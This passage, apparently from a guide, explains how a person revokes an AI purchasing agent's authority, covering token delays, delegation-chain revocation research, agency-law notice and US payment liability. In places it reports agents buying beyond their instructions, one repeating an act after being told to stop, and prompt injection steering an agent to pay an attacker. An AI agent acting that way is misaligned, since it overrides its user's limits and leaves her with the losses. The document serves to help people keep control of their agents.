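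The table below applies such delays to the agent from the earlier example, which makes 12 purchases an hour at $40 each. The times are invented, except for the 6,000 seconds. In every case, the user has also cancelled the refresh token.

| Arrangement | Longest delay | Purchases after revocation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token that lasts 6,000 seconds | 100 minutes | 20 | $800 |
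| Status list every 15 minutes, kept for an hour | 75 minutes | 15 | $600 |
| Self-contained token that lasts 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 | $120 |
| Live query, with answers reused for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 1 | $40 |
| Pushed alert that takes 10 seconds | 10 seconds | 1 at most | $40 at most |
| Live query before every purchase | Close to zero | 0 | $0 |

These delays are part of P, the propagation time in the earlier bound on losses. P depends on the slowest counterparty, so nine shops that query the issuer before every sale don't help much if the tenth keeps a status list for an hour and the agent goes on buying there. If the slowest service can take 75 minutes to shut the agent out, the caterer's test at 9:20 may show that it still has access even though she did everything right, so she should test again after 10:30.

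### Why delegation chains are hard

All of this assumes that someone knows which credentials exist. Knowing this is difficult when an agent passes work to other agents, because the caterer may never have heard of those agents and different companies may have issued their tokens. The cascade in the OAuth revocation standard covers only tokens from the same grant at the same server. South argues that a firm retiring an agent should delete the agent's identity, not just revoke its current credentials, and that the deletion has to reach every connected system. An administrator can arrange that within one company, but nobody is in charge of it across several.

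Cancelling everything further down the chain can also disable agents that other people rely on. Suppose the caterer's business partner runs an event-planning agent. That agent and the caterer's purchasing agent have each authorized a delivery agent to book vans on the firm's account, and the delivery agent uses a routing agent at another company. If the caterer revokes the purchasing agent, should the delivery agent stop too?

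Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, say no, because it still has valid authority from the partner. Their design treats each grant as a separate link that the person who made it can withdraw. An agent keeps its authority as long as at least one unbroken chain of valid grants connects it to a principal. If G is the whole network of grants and e is the grant that somebody withdraws, the agents that should lose authority are

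**T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G without e)**

Here reach means the set of agents that a principal's authority extends to, and the backslash means "leaving out". The system lists every agent with authority before the withdrawal and removes from the list those that still have it afterwards. In the caterer's case, the purchasing, event-planning, delivery and routing agents have authority before the withdrawal. The last three still have it afterwards, so only the purchasing agent loses it.

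A simpler system would disable everything below the purchasing agent in the chain, including the delivery and routing agents, and the partner's vans would not arrive. Liu and colleagues call this over-revocation. They also describe the opposite mistake. If the partner had never authorized the delivery agent, the routing agent should lose its authority too, but a system with access only to the first company's records would fail to revoke it.

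The problem is harder if the partner revokes her event-planning agent at the same moment. Each withdrawal on its own would leave the delivery agent with one valid grant, so a system that works out the two withdrawals separately and combines the results will disable the two agents at the top but leave the delivery and routing agents running without authority. The correct method removes both grants first and then checks which agents are still connected. Liu and colleagues tested the separate calculation on nearly 40,000 sets of withdrawals in randomly generated networks, and it missed at least one agent in about 21% of them. This error matters most in an emergency, when people revoke several things at once.

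They also tested the method on 500 runs of workflows built with LangGraph, a popular toolkit for AI agents. In 320 withdrawals, an agent that had lost one grant still had another. VERA kept the agent working every time, while the follow-the-chain method always disabled it. The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because each method did what its definition requires, and the 500 runs were 25 workflow cases repeated 20 times each. The more informative result is that 13 of the 25 cases had an agent with more than one source of authority, as did 31 of 47 workflow diagrams that the researchers extracted from other developers' applications. Neither sample measures how common this is among consumer agents, but the problem evidently occurs outside contrived examples.

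To apply the rule, a bank or shop must know that it has received the complete network of grants. VERA requires a signature on every grant, and the company that runs each agent also signs a full list of the grants the agent has accepted. This prevents anyone from making a properly authorized agent look cut off by leaving out one of its grants. Checking the evidence for a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second, which is acceptable because a shop has to do it only when a revocation arrives, not at every purchase.

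The rule fits only situations where any one grant is enough. If the firm required both partners to approve van bookings, the delivery agent should stop as soon as either withdrew approval. VERA also leaves open how news of a revocation reaches everyone. Liu and colleagues suggest that whoever builds that part should allow for the acts an agent performs before the revocation takes effect. They estimate the number of these acts as the agent's rate of activity times the sum of the token lifetime and the delivery delay. An agent that acts 12 times an hour, with a 100-minute token and a five-minute delivery delay, would perform an estimated 21 such acts.

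### Work that no longer needs the token

VERA determines whether the delivery agent may continue, but not what happens to a van it was already booking for the caterer's purchasing agent. Services commonly check a token when a request arrives. After accepting the request, a service may queue the job, hold stock or set a timer, and finish the work later under its own internal permissions. It doesn't check the token again, so revoking the token doesn't stop the job, as with the caterer's second batch of dishes.

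*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists the places where authority can survive in this way. Besides credentials and sessions, they include queued messages, timers, recurring jobs, reservations, automatic retries and webhooks (standing instructions to notify another program when something happens). The list is a useful guide for the fourth emergency step. For example, the caterer should check the dish merchant for unshipped orders and repeat deliveries, and the bank for future-dated transfers.

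Cancelling a task may not stop the work. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools, and A2A, through which agents pass tasks to one another, both let a program request cancellation. Zhu and Wang point out that neither protocol treats an acknowledgement of that request as proof that the underlying work has stopped. This is sensible, since a remote company can't promise to recall something it has already sent, but a user who sees "cancelled" on the screen could easily assume the work has stopped.

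Their main counterexample involves a remote program that works under authority from two separate sources. In the caterer's case, the program is the delivery agent, and its authority comes from her and her partner. On Friday at 9:00, her purchasing agent gets a van company to hold a van for Saturday and queues a message telling the delivery agent to confirm the booking at 5 p.m. At 9:15 she revokes the purchasing agent's authority. She gets an accurate reply that the task is cancelled, the token no longer works, and the purchasing agent's program has exited. At 5 p.m. the delivery agent reads the message and confirms the van at her expense.

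Shutting down the delivery agent would prevent this, but it would also stop the partner's deliveries. If the agent keeps running, it might use the partner's permission to complete the caterer's booking, even though the partner never agreed to that van.

### A cut, and a fence at each service

Zhu and Wang want a system that can establish when one person's withdrawn authority can no longer cause any new act. They call this condition root-scoped quiescence. "Root-scoped" means that it concerns a single source of authority, so the partner's work can continue.

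The process starts with a cut, a permanent entry in a central record that retires the caterer's grant. From then on, no one can use that grant to issue new credentials or widen old ones. The cut doesn't stop existing credentials and jobs, because the van company's computers haven't received notice of it yet.

Each service then puts up a fence, a rule applied at its final check before an act goes ahead. From then on, the service refuses any act that depends on the retired grant, even if it accepted the request earlier. If the cut happens at 9:15 and the van company's fence goes up at 9:40, a booking that the company finally accepts at 9:30 stands, but the company has to issue a receipt showing that it accepted the booking before the fence went up. The 5 p.m. confirmation fails because the van company checks the authority behind it at that time and finds that the caterer has withdrawn it.

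Messages between companies must be tracked separately. The delivery agent's outbox may be empty because it has just sent a booking that hasn't yet reached the van company's inbox. Both companies can then truthfully report that they have nothing pending, and the booking still goes through a second later. The protocol therefore gives every message a unique number and records one outcome for it: accepted by the receiver, rejected by the fence, or expired.

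A shared agent can continue a job only if the system explicitly moves the job to another valid grant. That grant must be sufficient by itself, and the transfer can't expand the job. If the partner really had authorized the Saturday van, the booking could continue under her authority. Otherwise it ends when the caterer's authority is revoked.

After querying every service, the system gives one of three answers. "Quiescent" means all the fences are up and every job and message is accounted for. "Not quiescent" means the system has found something still live, such as the queued confirmation. "Indeterminate" means the system can't determine which is true, perhaps because a service hasn't replied or has no way to put up a fence. The system never treats an unanswered request as a success, however much time passes. The caterer can do the same without special software by marking each service as closed,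 still open or unknown, and leaving it as unknown until it replies.

Zhu and Wang prove that the system will never wrongly report quiescence, given a number of assumptions. The most demanding are that the list of services is complete and that every service enforces its fence. They then ran 17 test cases, and all 17 matched the outcomes they had registered. The informative ones compare what happens to a late act that the agent had already scheduled:

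| What the controller did | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task only | 2 | The late act went through in both |
| Made the cut but put up no fence | 1 | The late act went through |
| Made the cut and put up a fence | 2 | The service refused the late act in both |
| Made the cut, put up a fence, then faced a restart or an out-of-date program | 2 | The service refused the late act in both |

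The act was of the same kind each time and the agent had scheduled it before anyone intervened, so the comparison is good evidence that the fence stopped it. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately falsified. But the tests involved no outside company. The "service" was a local program and the "acts" were harmless entries in a file. The results show that the design works as intended when everyone cooperates, but not whether a real bank or van company would build the fences.

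The guarantee also doesn't undo anything a service accepted before its fence went up. The dishes may still ship, and the year-long linen contract isn't cancelled, so any return or refund has to be arranged separately. Services outside the registered list aren't covered either. If a service offers no way to inspect its pending work, block it or wait for it to expire, an outsider can't tell whether the service has finished or is about to act, and its status should be reported as "indeterminate". That would be the status of the linen company, whose only connection to the caterer's revocation is an unopened email.

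## Telling counterparties: when agency law releases the principal

The caterer ended her agent's authority on Friday morning, so the agent no longer had permission to order. If the linen company accepts an order from it on Saturday, she may still have to pay. That depends on whether the company could reasonably believe, when it accepted, that the agent still had authority.

### How each kind of authority ends

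The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the main rules. Under section 2.03, apparent authority requires that the third party's belief in the agent's authority be traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. Section 3.06 lists the events that end actual authority, such as death, loss of capacity, an agreement between principal and agent, a change of circumstances, or revocation. Under section 3.10, a principal can revoke at any time, even if she promised the agent she wouldn't, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

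Under Section 3.11, the end of actual authority "does not by itself end any apparent authority". Apparent authority lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority, so it can end on Friday for one supplier and on Monday for another.

Higgins, in *The Effect of Insanity on Agency Transactions*, gives the example of a collector who asks a friend to bid up to £75 for a Sheraton table and writes to tell the auctioneers. The day before the sale, the collector finds a similar table for £50 and writes to the friend, but not the auctioneers, to withdraw the instruction. The friend bids anyway and gets the table for £40. The collector has to pay because nobody told the auctioneers about the withdrawal. Higgins prefers to say that the friend had lost his authority but kept his power to bind the collector. That description also fits an AI agent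 that keeps ordering from suppliers who know it and haven't been told that its authority was revoked.

The rule dates from a time when news of a revocation could take weeks to arrive. *The Legal Foundations of Apparent Authority*, by Barnes and Oldham, traces it to English judges of the early nineteenth century, when merchants depended on brokers in distant ports and had neither railways nor the telegraph. In *Pickering v Busk* (1812), a Hull merchant bought hemp and put it in the name of his London agent, who sold it. Lord Ellenborough held that the sale was valid because "strangers can only look to the acts of the parties" and cannot see a principal's private messages to his broker. Riedl and Desai likewise conclude that the principal of an AI agent bears the risk, because managing apparent authority is her job.

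The counterparty's belief must trace back to the principal, which limits her risk. In Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025), a man buys a gas-station uniform online, walks into the station and agrees to sell a customer some air fresheners. The customer's mistake is reasonable, but the station's owner owes nothing because the owner did nothing to cause it. Likewise, a stranger's AI agent doesn't bind the caterer by claiming to buy for her.

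It is less clear how section 3.10 would apply to software. A program can receive an instruction, but it is hard to say that it "has notice" of anything. Robb's experience with Muse shows that a program may also repeat an act after being told not to. If the program is only a tool, there is no agent to notify, and the dispute is only about what the counterparty could believe. If the provider is the agent, notice has to reach the provider. The caterer can cover both possibilities by pressing the stop button and sending the provider a written revocation.

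### The shoe seller, the store manager and the tyres

In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), an English Court of Appeal case, a husband had led a shoe seller to believe that his wife could order on credit and that he would pay. He then became insane and went into a mental home, and his wife ordered more boots and shoes from the seller, who didn't know about the husband's illness. When the husband recovered, the seller sued him for the price and won.

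The three judges agreed on little else. Lord Justice Brett thought that the husband's insanity had ended the wife's authority, but that when one of two innocent people must suffer a loss, it falls on the one whose representation caused it. Lord Justice Cotton didn't decide whether her authority had ended, because the husband was liable either way until the seller had notice. Lord Justice Bramwell thought that she had never lost it. Higgins concludes that the case doesn't settle when a principal's insanity ends an agent's authority. The case better supports the point about notice, which Brett and Cotton reached for different reasons. The court heard a butcher's claim against the same husband the next day, according to the 1879 law report *Supreme Court of Judicature, November 23*. Each tradesman who had relied on the husband could bring his own claim, and an AI agent may deal with hundreds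 of such counterparties.

American courts have applied the rule to business purchases. In the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Baum v. Rice-Stix Dry Goods Company* (1942), Jack Fine managed a store for his brother-in-law, Robert Baum, and ordered stock on Baum's account. After Baum sold him the store on June 10, 1939, Fine kept ordering from the same supplier, which kept billing Baum. Baum testified that he had told the supplier about the sale, but the supplier's witnesses denied it. The jury believed them, and Baum had to pay $606.73 for goods supplied to a store he no longer owned.

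Even one earlier transaction can leave a principal liable to a counterparty who wasn't told that the agent's authority had ended. In the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *Record v. Wagner* (1957), a farm owner had once paid a $202.50 bill for hay baling that his farmhand ordered. The next year the farmhand had become a tenant, but he lived in the same house and asked the same man to bale the hay "the same as last year". The owner had to pay that bill too, because outwardly nothing had changed and he hadn't told the baler otherwise. An AI agent that keeps writing from the same address in the same format after its authority ends shows even less outward change.

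A supplier with no such history is in a much weaker position. In *J.V. Kapadia & Company v Suva Motors Ltd* (1974), decided by the Fiji Court of Appeal, a man who had left a motor company more than two months earlier used its official order forms to obtain 31 tyres, worth $1,946.50, and took them away himself. The tyre dealer had never sold him tyres before, and nobody at the motor company had ever indicated that he could buy for it. The dealer bore the loss. The judges added that employers don't generally have to advertise every departure, because requiring them to do so would create "an impossible situation in the business world".

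These counterparties all supplied first and expected payment later, so blocking a card would not have protected Nunn, Baum or the farm owner. If an AI agent's card is blocked, a shop that takes payment at checkout will usually refuse the sale, but a supplier that sends monthly invoices won't know that anything has changed. Notice therefore matters most where the agent can spend without a working credential.

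### Which counterparties need which notice

Under American law, a counterparty can have notice in several ways. It may know that the authority has ended. It may have reason to know, because the facts would lead a sensible person to conclude that it has ended, or at least to ask whether it has. It may also have received a notification, which is a message the principal sends in a suitable way to change their legal position. A notification can count even if nobody reads it. Publication, such as a newspaper advertisement, is the weakest form of notice.

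A treatise by Floyd Mechem, quoted in *Necessity Of Notice Of Termination Of Agent's Authority*, set the usual standard. People who have dealt with the agent, or had notice of its authority, may expect "reasonable and timely notice" when that authority ends. The 1958 *Restatement (Second) of Agency* turned this standard into a list. The examples in the table are invented.

| Counterparty | Example | Notice under the 1958 list |
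|---|---|---|
| Has given or received credit through the agent | A dish supplier that invoices monthly | Direct notification |
| The principal introduced the agent to it | A linen company she told to expect the agent's orders | Direct notification |
| Has begun dealing with the agent, as the principal should know | A tent company that has sent a quote | Direct notification |
| Relies on a document the principal gave the agent | A buyer who has seen a power of attorney | Direct notification |
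| Knows of the agent only in general | A local florist that has heard about it | An advertisement or other suitable publicity |

The table leaves out a counterparty that has never heard of the agent. Such a counterparty has no earlier belief in the agent's authority for a notice to correct, as the tyre dealer found.

Under the 1958 list, the principal could notify the counterparty directly by telling it in person, or by delivering a written notice to its place of business or its usual address for business messages and letting a reasonable time pass. Nobody had to read the written notice. Under that rule, the caterer's email of 9:15 on Friday morning could well have taken effect by Friday evening, although nobody at the linen company opened it until Monday. Saturday's request to double the order would then have come too late to bind her.

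Section 3.11 of the third Restatement has no such list and tests only whether the belief is still reasonable. The linen company could argue that small firms don't read email at weekends. The caterer could reply that a firm with staff to accept a Saturday order also has staff to check the inbox. Her argument seems better if the same employee would have handled both messages, but it is weaker if an automatic system took the order while the office was shut. Either way, the law may release her before the revocation window closes.

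If the agent logs in with the caterer's password, a shop that never knew about the agent thinks it is dealing with her, as Robb's buyer did with him. Apparent authority fits this case badly, but the shop can argue estoppel under section 2.05. A person who carelessly causes someone to believe that a transaction is hers, or who knows of the belief and doesn't take reasonable steps to correct it, can be liable if the other party relies on it to its detriment. Notifying such a shop is therefore worthwhile too.

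### Germany's rules, and what a register adds

The German Civil Code ties the end of authority more closely to the way the principal announced it. Under section 170, if she granted the authority by telling the counterparty, it continues towards that counterparty until she tells the counterparty that it has ended. Under section 171, if she announced it by a separate message or by public notice, it lasts until she withdraws the announcement in the same way. Under section 172, a written authorization that the agent can show people remains effective until the agent returns it or the principal has it declared invalid. Section 173 denies the protection of these rules to a counterparty that knew or should have known that the authority had ended.

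This gives a principal clearer instructions than "until it is no longer reasonable". If the caterer had introduced the agent by email or in a notice on her website, she would announce the revocation the same way. Section 172 works less well for software, because returning an electronic document doesn't remove the copies. A signed mandate with a short expiry date partly avoids this problem.

Chinese law also protects counterparties that have reason to believe in an agent's authority, under article 172 of the Civil Code. *LEGO* (2026), which tests AI systems on legal questions, includes a case in which an employee leaves a firm with some of its stamped blank contracts and uses one the next day. The firm had sent notice of his removal to its long-term partners, including the one that signed, but the benchmark's official answer is that the contract binds the firm. The paper cautions that the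 answer might change if the partner had effectively received and understood the notice. That seems right, so the official answer is poor authority for ignoring a notice. But the example shows why a firm should also recover the stamped forms, or whatever the agent uses in their place.

Germany's commercial register can make a notice effective against people who never saw it. A business that gives a manager a *Prokura*, a broad power to act for it, must register the power and later register its end. Until the end is registered and published, the business can't rely on it against someone who didn't know the power had ended. After publication it can, though for the first 15 days a counterparty is protected if it proves that it neither knew nor should have known.

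AI agents have no equivalent, and software can't hold a *Prokura*. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose a register of AI agents but accept that an entry would bind outsiders only if legislation provided for it.

### Powers of attorney, and powers she can't revoke

A power of attorney is harder to withdraw than an informal permission because its purpose is to let strangers rely on it. More than half of US states have adopted some version of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act. Under section 119, a person who accepts a notarized power in good faith can rely on it unless she actually knows it has ended; having reason to know isn't enough. A company has actual knowledge only if the employee handling the transaction does, so a revocation notice sent to another department may not help the principal.

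Section 120 discourages counterparties from refusing valid powers of attorney. The standard version gives a bank seven business days to accept the document or ask for more proof, such as the agent's sworn certification, and five more to accept after the proof arrives. If the bank refuses without a permitted reason, a court can order it to accept and make it pay the other side's legal costs. Permitted reasons include knowledge that the power was revoked and a good-faith belief that the agent lacks authority for the act. States have changed these details, and some apply the duty only to powers on an official form.

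This protection makes sense because people often sign these documents in case they become too ill to act, and a power that every bank treats with suspicion is useless when they need it. The case for giving a shopping agent such a document is much weaker. The act also defines an agent as a person, so it probably doesn't cover a power that names software. A power that names the agent provider might qualify, but a user who signed one would give up the easier standard of section 3.11.

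A "power given as security" works differently because it protects the person who holds it. Suppose the caterer borrows money to buy a van and gives the lender power to sell it if she stops paying. Under sections 3.12 and 3.13, that power survives her revocation and even her death, unless they agreed otherwise. It ends when she repays the loan or the lender gives it up. If the lender uses an AI agent to exercise the power, the caterer can't revoke the power by telling the agent to stop.

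She can revoke her own purchasing agent's authority, because the agent acts for her benefit and secures no debt. An agent provider couldn't make that authority irrevocable just by calling it irrevocable in the terms of service. She should still check whether any program on her accounts belongs to a lender before she sends everyone the same revocation.

### Does a dead token count as notice?

Suppose the caterer's agent has bought from 300 businesses. Telephoning them all would take 25 hours at five minutes a call. Blycha and colleagues argue that conventional notice can't keep pace with an agent that deals with many counterparties at machine speed. The systems that cancel credentials already send signals much faster, but no court has decided whether those signals count as legal notice.

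The caterer's position is strongest when a shop checked the agent's token, learned that it was inactive and sold to the agent anyway. Where a contract requires the shop to verify authority, Blycha and colleagues think the shop would struggle to show that it reasonably relied on a credential that failed. They would also have the contract say that a recorded revocation counts as notice. Their paper promotes a system they designed, but the argument doesn't depend on that system.

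It would also be inconsistent for a merchant to treat a working token as the caterer's word that the agent may buy, but ignore a token that no longer works. FBT Gibbons' *The Authority Problem* observes that merchants who deal with AI agents rarely see anything the principal said. They rely instead on technical signals that a platform has arranged, such as tokens, sessions and platform credentials.

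The merchant can reply that the two signals aren't equally informative. Tokens stop working for many innocent reasons, and the issuer isn't supposed to tell the merchant which one applies. An agent whose token has failed may properly return a minute later with a new one. So a failed check is a strong reason to refuse that request, or to ask the customer about it, but weak evidence that she has ended the agent's authority. If the agent then emails an order to a salesperson who knows nothing about tokens, the earlier failure may not help the customer much.

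An entry on a status list that the shop never downloaded is weaker still. The shop doesn't know of the revocation, and nobody has sent it anything. The caterer would have to show that a reasonable shop would have checked the list. That is plausible if the shop had agreed to check it before each sale, or had kept its copy long after the permitted time. A shop whose copy was still within that time would seem to have acted reasonably. Without a contract or a statute, the entry is at best a form of publication, which wasn't enough under the 1958 list for counterparties that had dealt with the agent on credit.

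Automated messages are the most contestable of the three, because the message does reach the counterparty. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, treats an electronic record as received once it enters the system the recipient uses for such records, in a form that system can process, even if no individual knows about it. If a company lets its software accept orders without human review, there is some fairness in holding it to revocations the software accepts the same way.

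But a company that receives a message has not necessarily been told of a revocation. A "session revoked" alert may mean only that the user changed her password, and it goes to a security system that may have no connection to sales. The Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods, has a sensible middle rule for organizations. A notice counts from the time it would have reached the person handling the deal if the organization had used due diligence. A court that borrowed this rule would ask whether the company had a reasonable routine for passing revocations to the people or programs that take its orders. A plain message that "this customer has ended this agent's authority" would probably count within minutes at a large online shop, and perhaps the next working day at a linen company.

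It is also unclear whether the company has notice if its own AI agent reads the message. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* considers the reverse situation, in which a consumer's agent clicks through a business's terms, and finds no settled answer on whether the consumer has notice of them. Businesses that want an agent's click to bind the consumer will find it awkward to argue that they lack notice of what their own agents read.

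For now, the caterer should treat technical signals as useful evidence and send ordinary notices as well.

### Whom to tell first, what to write and what to keep

She doesn't need to make 300 calls before lunch. If 240 of the businesses take payment only at checkout, the blocked card will stop most new purchases there. The other 60 can bind her without a card, and at five minutes each they take five hours. A sensible order is:

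1. The agent provider, and any company she knows to be running a sub-agent.
2. Her bank and card issuer, which have their own notice rules under payment law.
3. Businesses with an order, quote or contract from the agent that is still open.
4. Suppliers that give her credit, starting with those that allow the largest orders.
5. Everyone else the agent has dealt with, by a single batch of emails.
6. The public, through a notice on her website and an automatic reply from the agent's old address.

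She should telephone the businesses in the third and fourth groups, then send the notice in writing from an address the agent does not control. An agent with access to her inbox could delete the replies, and a hijacked one could send a second message withdrawing the notice. A supplier may reasonably distrust a revocation from an unknown address, so the call also lets it check that the notice is genuine.

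The notice has to identify the agent in a way the recipient can match to its own records. Fortune (2026) points out that a retailer may recognize the agent provider without identifying the particular agent, while the payment service labels the same customer differently. "My AI agent" may mean nothing to a supplier that knows only an account number. The caterer's notice to the linen company might read:

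> At 9:15 a.m. on Friday, November 20, this business permanently ended the authority of the AI agent that has placed orders on account 4471. Please refuse any new order, change or renewal from it, or from any program acting for it. This includes requests you have received but not yet accepted. The account stays open, and the owner will place orders by telephone. Please reply with the time you received this message and a list of all open orders.

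The sentence about unaccepted requests matters because she can usually withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it. Keeping the account open follows the principle in *Delegation Rights* (2026) that a user should be able to end a program's authority without ending her relationship with the service. If she only wants a freeze, she should call it one and say how she will lift it, since suppliers may take a second "permanent" revocation less seriously.

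The notice applies only to future dealings, so she has to dispute the year-long linen contract separately. But it does stop the company from relying on the agent's authority to renew the contract or place a larger order.

Baum lost after a jury disbelieved his account of what he had told the supplier. The caterer should therefore keep the notice with its full email headers, any delivery receipt, the replies, and a log of calls with the time and the name of the person she spoke to. She should also save the provider's confirmation and the time each credential stopped working, and export the agent's activity log before she deletes the account. She should store all these records where the agent can't access them.

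According to a comment on a draft technical standard, quoted in a mailing-list message from Di Maio, a record can establish that an action occurred, and under which identity, without establishing that the delegation still held at that moment. A supplier's log of a Saturday order has that weakness. To answer the log, the caterer needs a record of when she revoked the agent's authority and a separate one of when the supplier learned of this, with both times in the same time zone.

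## Stopping bank and card payments in the United States

When the caterer tells the linen company that the agent's authority has ended, she limits what she owes the company, but her bank goes on paying any charge that arrives with the right card number or password. Payment law has separate rules on revocation, which depend on the kind of account. Regulation E covers debit cards and most other electronic payments from personal accounts. Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code covers most electronic transfers that businesses send.

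Regulation E applies only to accounts that people hold mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't protect the caterer's business account. Suppose she has a second agent that shops for her household, and she gave it the debit card number for her personal checking account.

### Why the call to the bank matters most

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation E. Under the regulation's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. This seems to protect a user whose agent overspends. For example, an agent asked to buy vacuum bags has no actual authority to buy a $700 vacuum cleaner.

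However, the definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave an "access device" (a card, code or other means of getting into the account) until she notifies the bank that "transfers by that person are no longer authorized". The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority granted, and makes the consumer "fully liable" for the transfers before she notifies the bank. That is reasonable when a nephew borrows a debit card to withdraw $20 and takes $200, since the bank can't know what she told him.

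She therefore probably has to pay for the vacuum cleaner. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* reaches the same conclusion about an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price.

In agency law, the caterer ends actual authority by telling the agent and apparent authority by telling each counterparty. Under Regulation E, a phone call to the bank changes her position with it, but those two steps and pressing the stop button do not. If she calls at 9:15, she bears the loss from a $400 purchase the agent started at 9:14, while the bank generally bears the loss from one started at 9:16. This holds even if the bank can't tell the agent's use of the card from her own, so the bank has good reason to replace the card at once.

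The call doesn't apply to earlier transfers. Since the definition depends on who initiated a transfer, she is probably still responsible for a purchase that the agent started on Thursday, even if the money leaves her account on Monday. She also can't keep the goods and claim that she got no benefit. In *New Reg E Liability*, the bank lawyer Lande (2026) expects the benefit requirement to be an obstacle for consumers who dispute an agent's purchases.

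The CFPB's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* lets a consumer notify her bank in person, by telephone or in writing. Notice counts once she has taken reasonable steps to inform the bank, even if the right employee never hears of it, and a letter counts when she mails it. These rules concern the liability limits described below. The exclusion for people who were given a card has no separate rule on notice, but it would be odd if it required more of her.

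Freezing the card in the bank's app is legally weaker than calling the bank. A freeze may stop the next purchase, but it doesn't show the bank whose authority has ended, and the agent may also have her online banking password. She should freeze the card and then call.

Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* calls the division of losses between user and bank "largely settled". In its view, a user who shares her credentials, whether with a person or an AI, bears the losses until she notifies the bank, unless the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the retail banks' trade group, treats the same question as open. Chargeflow, which sells software for payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. Goodwin is probably right about an agent that merely overspends,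 because a court can treat the agent like the nephew. The question seems less settled in cases that depend on the other words of the definition.

### Whether the agent is a "person" and its token an "access device"

Under Regulation E, an unauthorized transfer must come from a person other than the consumer, and a "person" is a human being or an organization, not a program. If no other person was involved, the purchase looks like the user's own, made with a tool. A user who tries to escape the exclusion by arguing that she never gave her card to a "person" therefore undermines her own claim that the transfer was unauthorized.

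A better argument is that the person is the agent's provider, a company that usually runs the agent on its own servers. The exclusion would then apply until she notified the bank, and she would be protected afterwards. The argument is weaker for an open-source agent running on her own laptop, because no outside company operates it. If she calls the bank but leaves that program running, the bank can plausibly say she is still making the payments herself. Her notice should name both the agent and the provider, and she should still shut the program down.

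A password or card number is clearly an access device. A token that works only with the agent's private key may not be one, because the definition covers means of access that "may be used by the consumer", and the consumer can't use the token directly. A bank would argue that the consumer uses it through the agent, and that the words "other means of access" are broad.

If such a token isn't an access device, neither the exclusion nor the $50 and $500 liability limits for lost or stolen devices apply. A purchase beyond her instructions could then be unauthorized, and she would owe nothing if she reported it within 60 days of the bank's sending the statement. A consumer who shared her password would have much less protection than one who used a safer token. That difference might usefully encourage consumers to choose tokens, but the CFPB didn't write the definition for that purpose, and a court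 may well prefer to treat the token as a kind of card.

### When a stranger gives the orders

The exclusion doesn't cover someone who got the access device through fraud or robbery. Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a transfer is also unauthorized if a hacker makes it using account details stolen from a company the consumer had shared them with. So if criminals break into the agent provider's computers, copy her debit card number and use it themselves, she has a strong claim.

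Prompt injection is harder to classify because the agent pays the attacker with credentials the consumer gave it, and the attacker may never see the card number. One of the CFPB's examples helps the consumer. In it, a fraudster hacks into a consumer's phone and pays himself from her mobile wallet. The CFPB treats the transfer as unauthorized even though the fraudster, like the attacker, used access that the consumer had set up properly.

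The bank can compare the agent to a bookkeeper who pays a fake invoice. The bookkeeper had authority to pay bills and was deceived, but nobody else operated the account. On that view, the agent or its provider initiated the transfer, and the exclusion applies. The phone example seems closer when hidden text takes over the agent completely, while the bookkeeper is the better comparison when the agent accepts an ordinary-looking false invoice as real. Many real attacks will fall between the two.

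Lande also asks whether a provider fraudulently induces a consumer to share her card if its agent then buys 260 chicken nuggets. Usually it doesn't, because a bad purchase alone doesn't prove fraud. The consumer would also need evidence that the provider knowingly misrepresented what the agent would do.

The bank has to prove that a transfer was authorized, as the Consumer Bankers Association notes, and this helps the consumer somewhat. But a customer who tells the bank that she gave her agent the card has supplied much of that proof, so it matters that she also explains what happened next.

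### What a late call costs

For a lost or stolen access device, the consumer's liability depends on how soon she reports it:

- **Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft:** no more than $50.
- **Later than that:** no more than $500. The bank can charge her for transfers after the two days only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented them.
- **More than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorized transfer:** no limit on transfers after the 60th day that an earlier report would have prevented.

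The two business days don't include the day she learns of the loss or any day the bank isn't open for substantially all its business. If a thief steals her debit card on Monday, November 16, 2026, and she notices that day, her two days expire at the end of Wednesday. The table compares the thief with an agent that makes the same purchases against her instructions, assuming that the exclusion applies to the agent and that she keeps none of the goods.

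| Purchase | Thief, she calls Wednesday evening | Thief, she calls Friday at 9:15 a.m. | Her agent, she calls Friday at 9:15 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, $300 | $50 | $50 | $300 |
| Thursday, $700 | $0 | $450 | $700 |
| Friday afternoon, $400 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **She pays** | **$50** | **$500** | **$1,000** |

If she had called about the agent on Wednesday evening, she would have paid $300. Each call makes the bank liable for all later purchases, but the $50 and $500 limits don't cap what she owes for the agent's earlier ones.

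The 60-day rule matters for small charges that nobody notices. If the bank sends a statement on November 30, 2026, the period ends on January 29, 2027. The bank must extend these periods if the customer has a good reason for reporting late, such as a hospital stay.

Carelessness doesn't raise the consumer's liability, so the limits apply even if she wrote her PIN on the card. But a careful user who chooses a reputable agent and gives it clear instructions may have to pay for everything it spends before she calls the bank. This uncomfortable difference is defensible in that she chose the agent and the bank didn't, but few people are likely to expect it.

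### Recurring payments need a separate order

Suppose an AI agent signed its user up for a meal-kit subscription that takes $80 from her checking account every month. The company starts each payment, so telling the bank that the agent is no longer authorized may not stop the payments.

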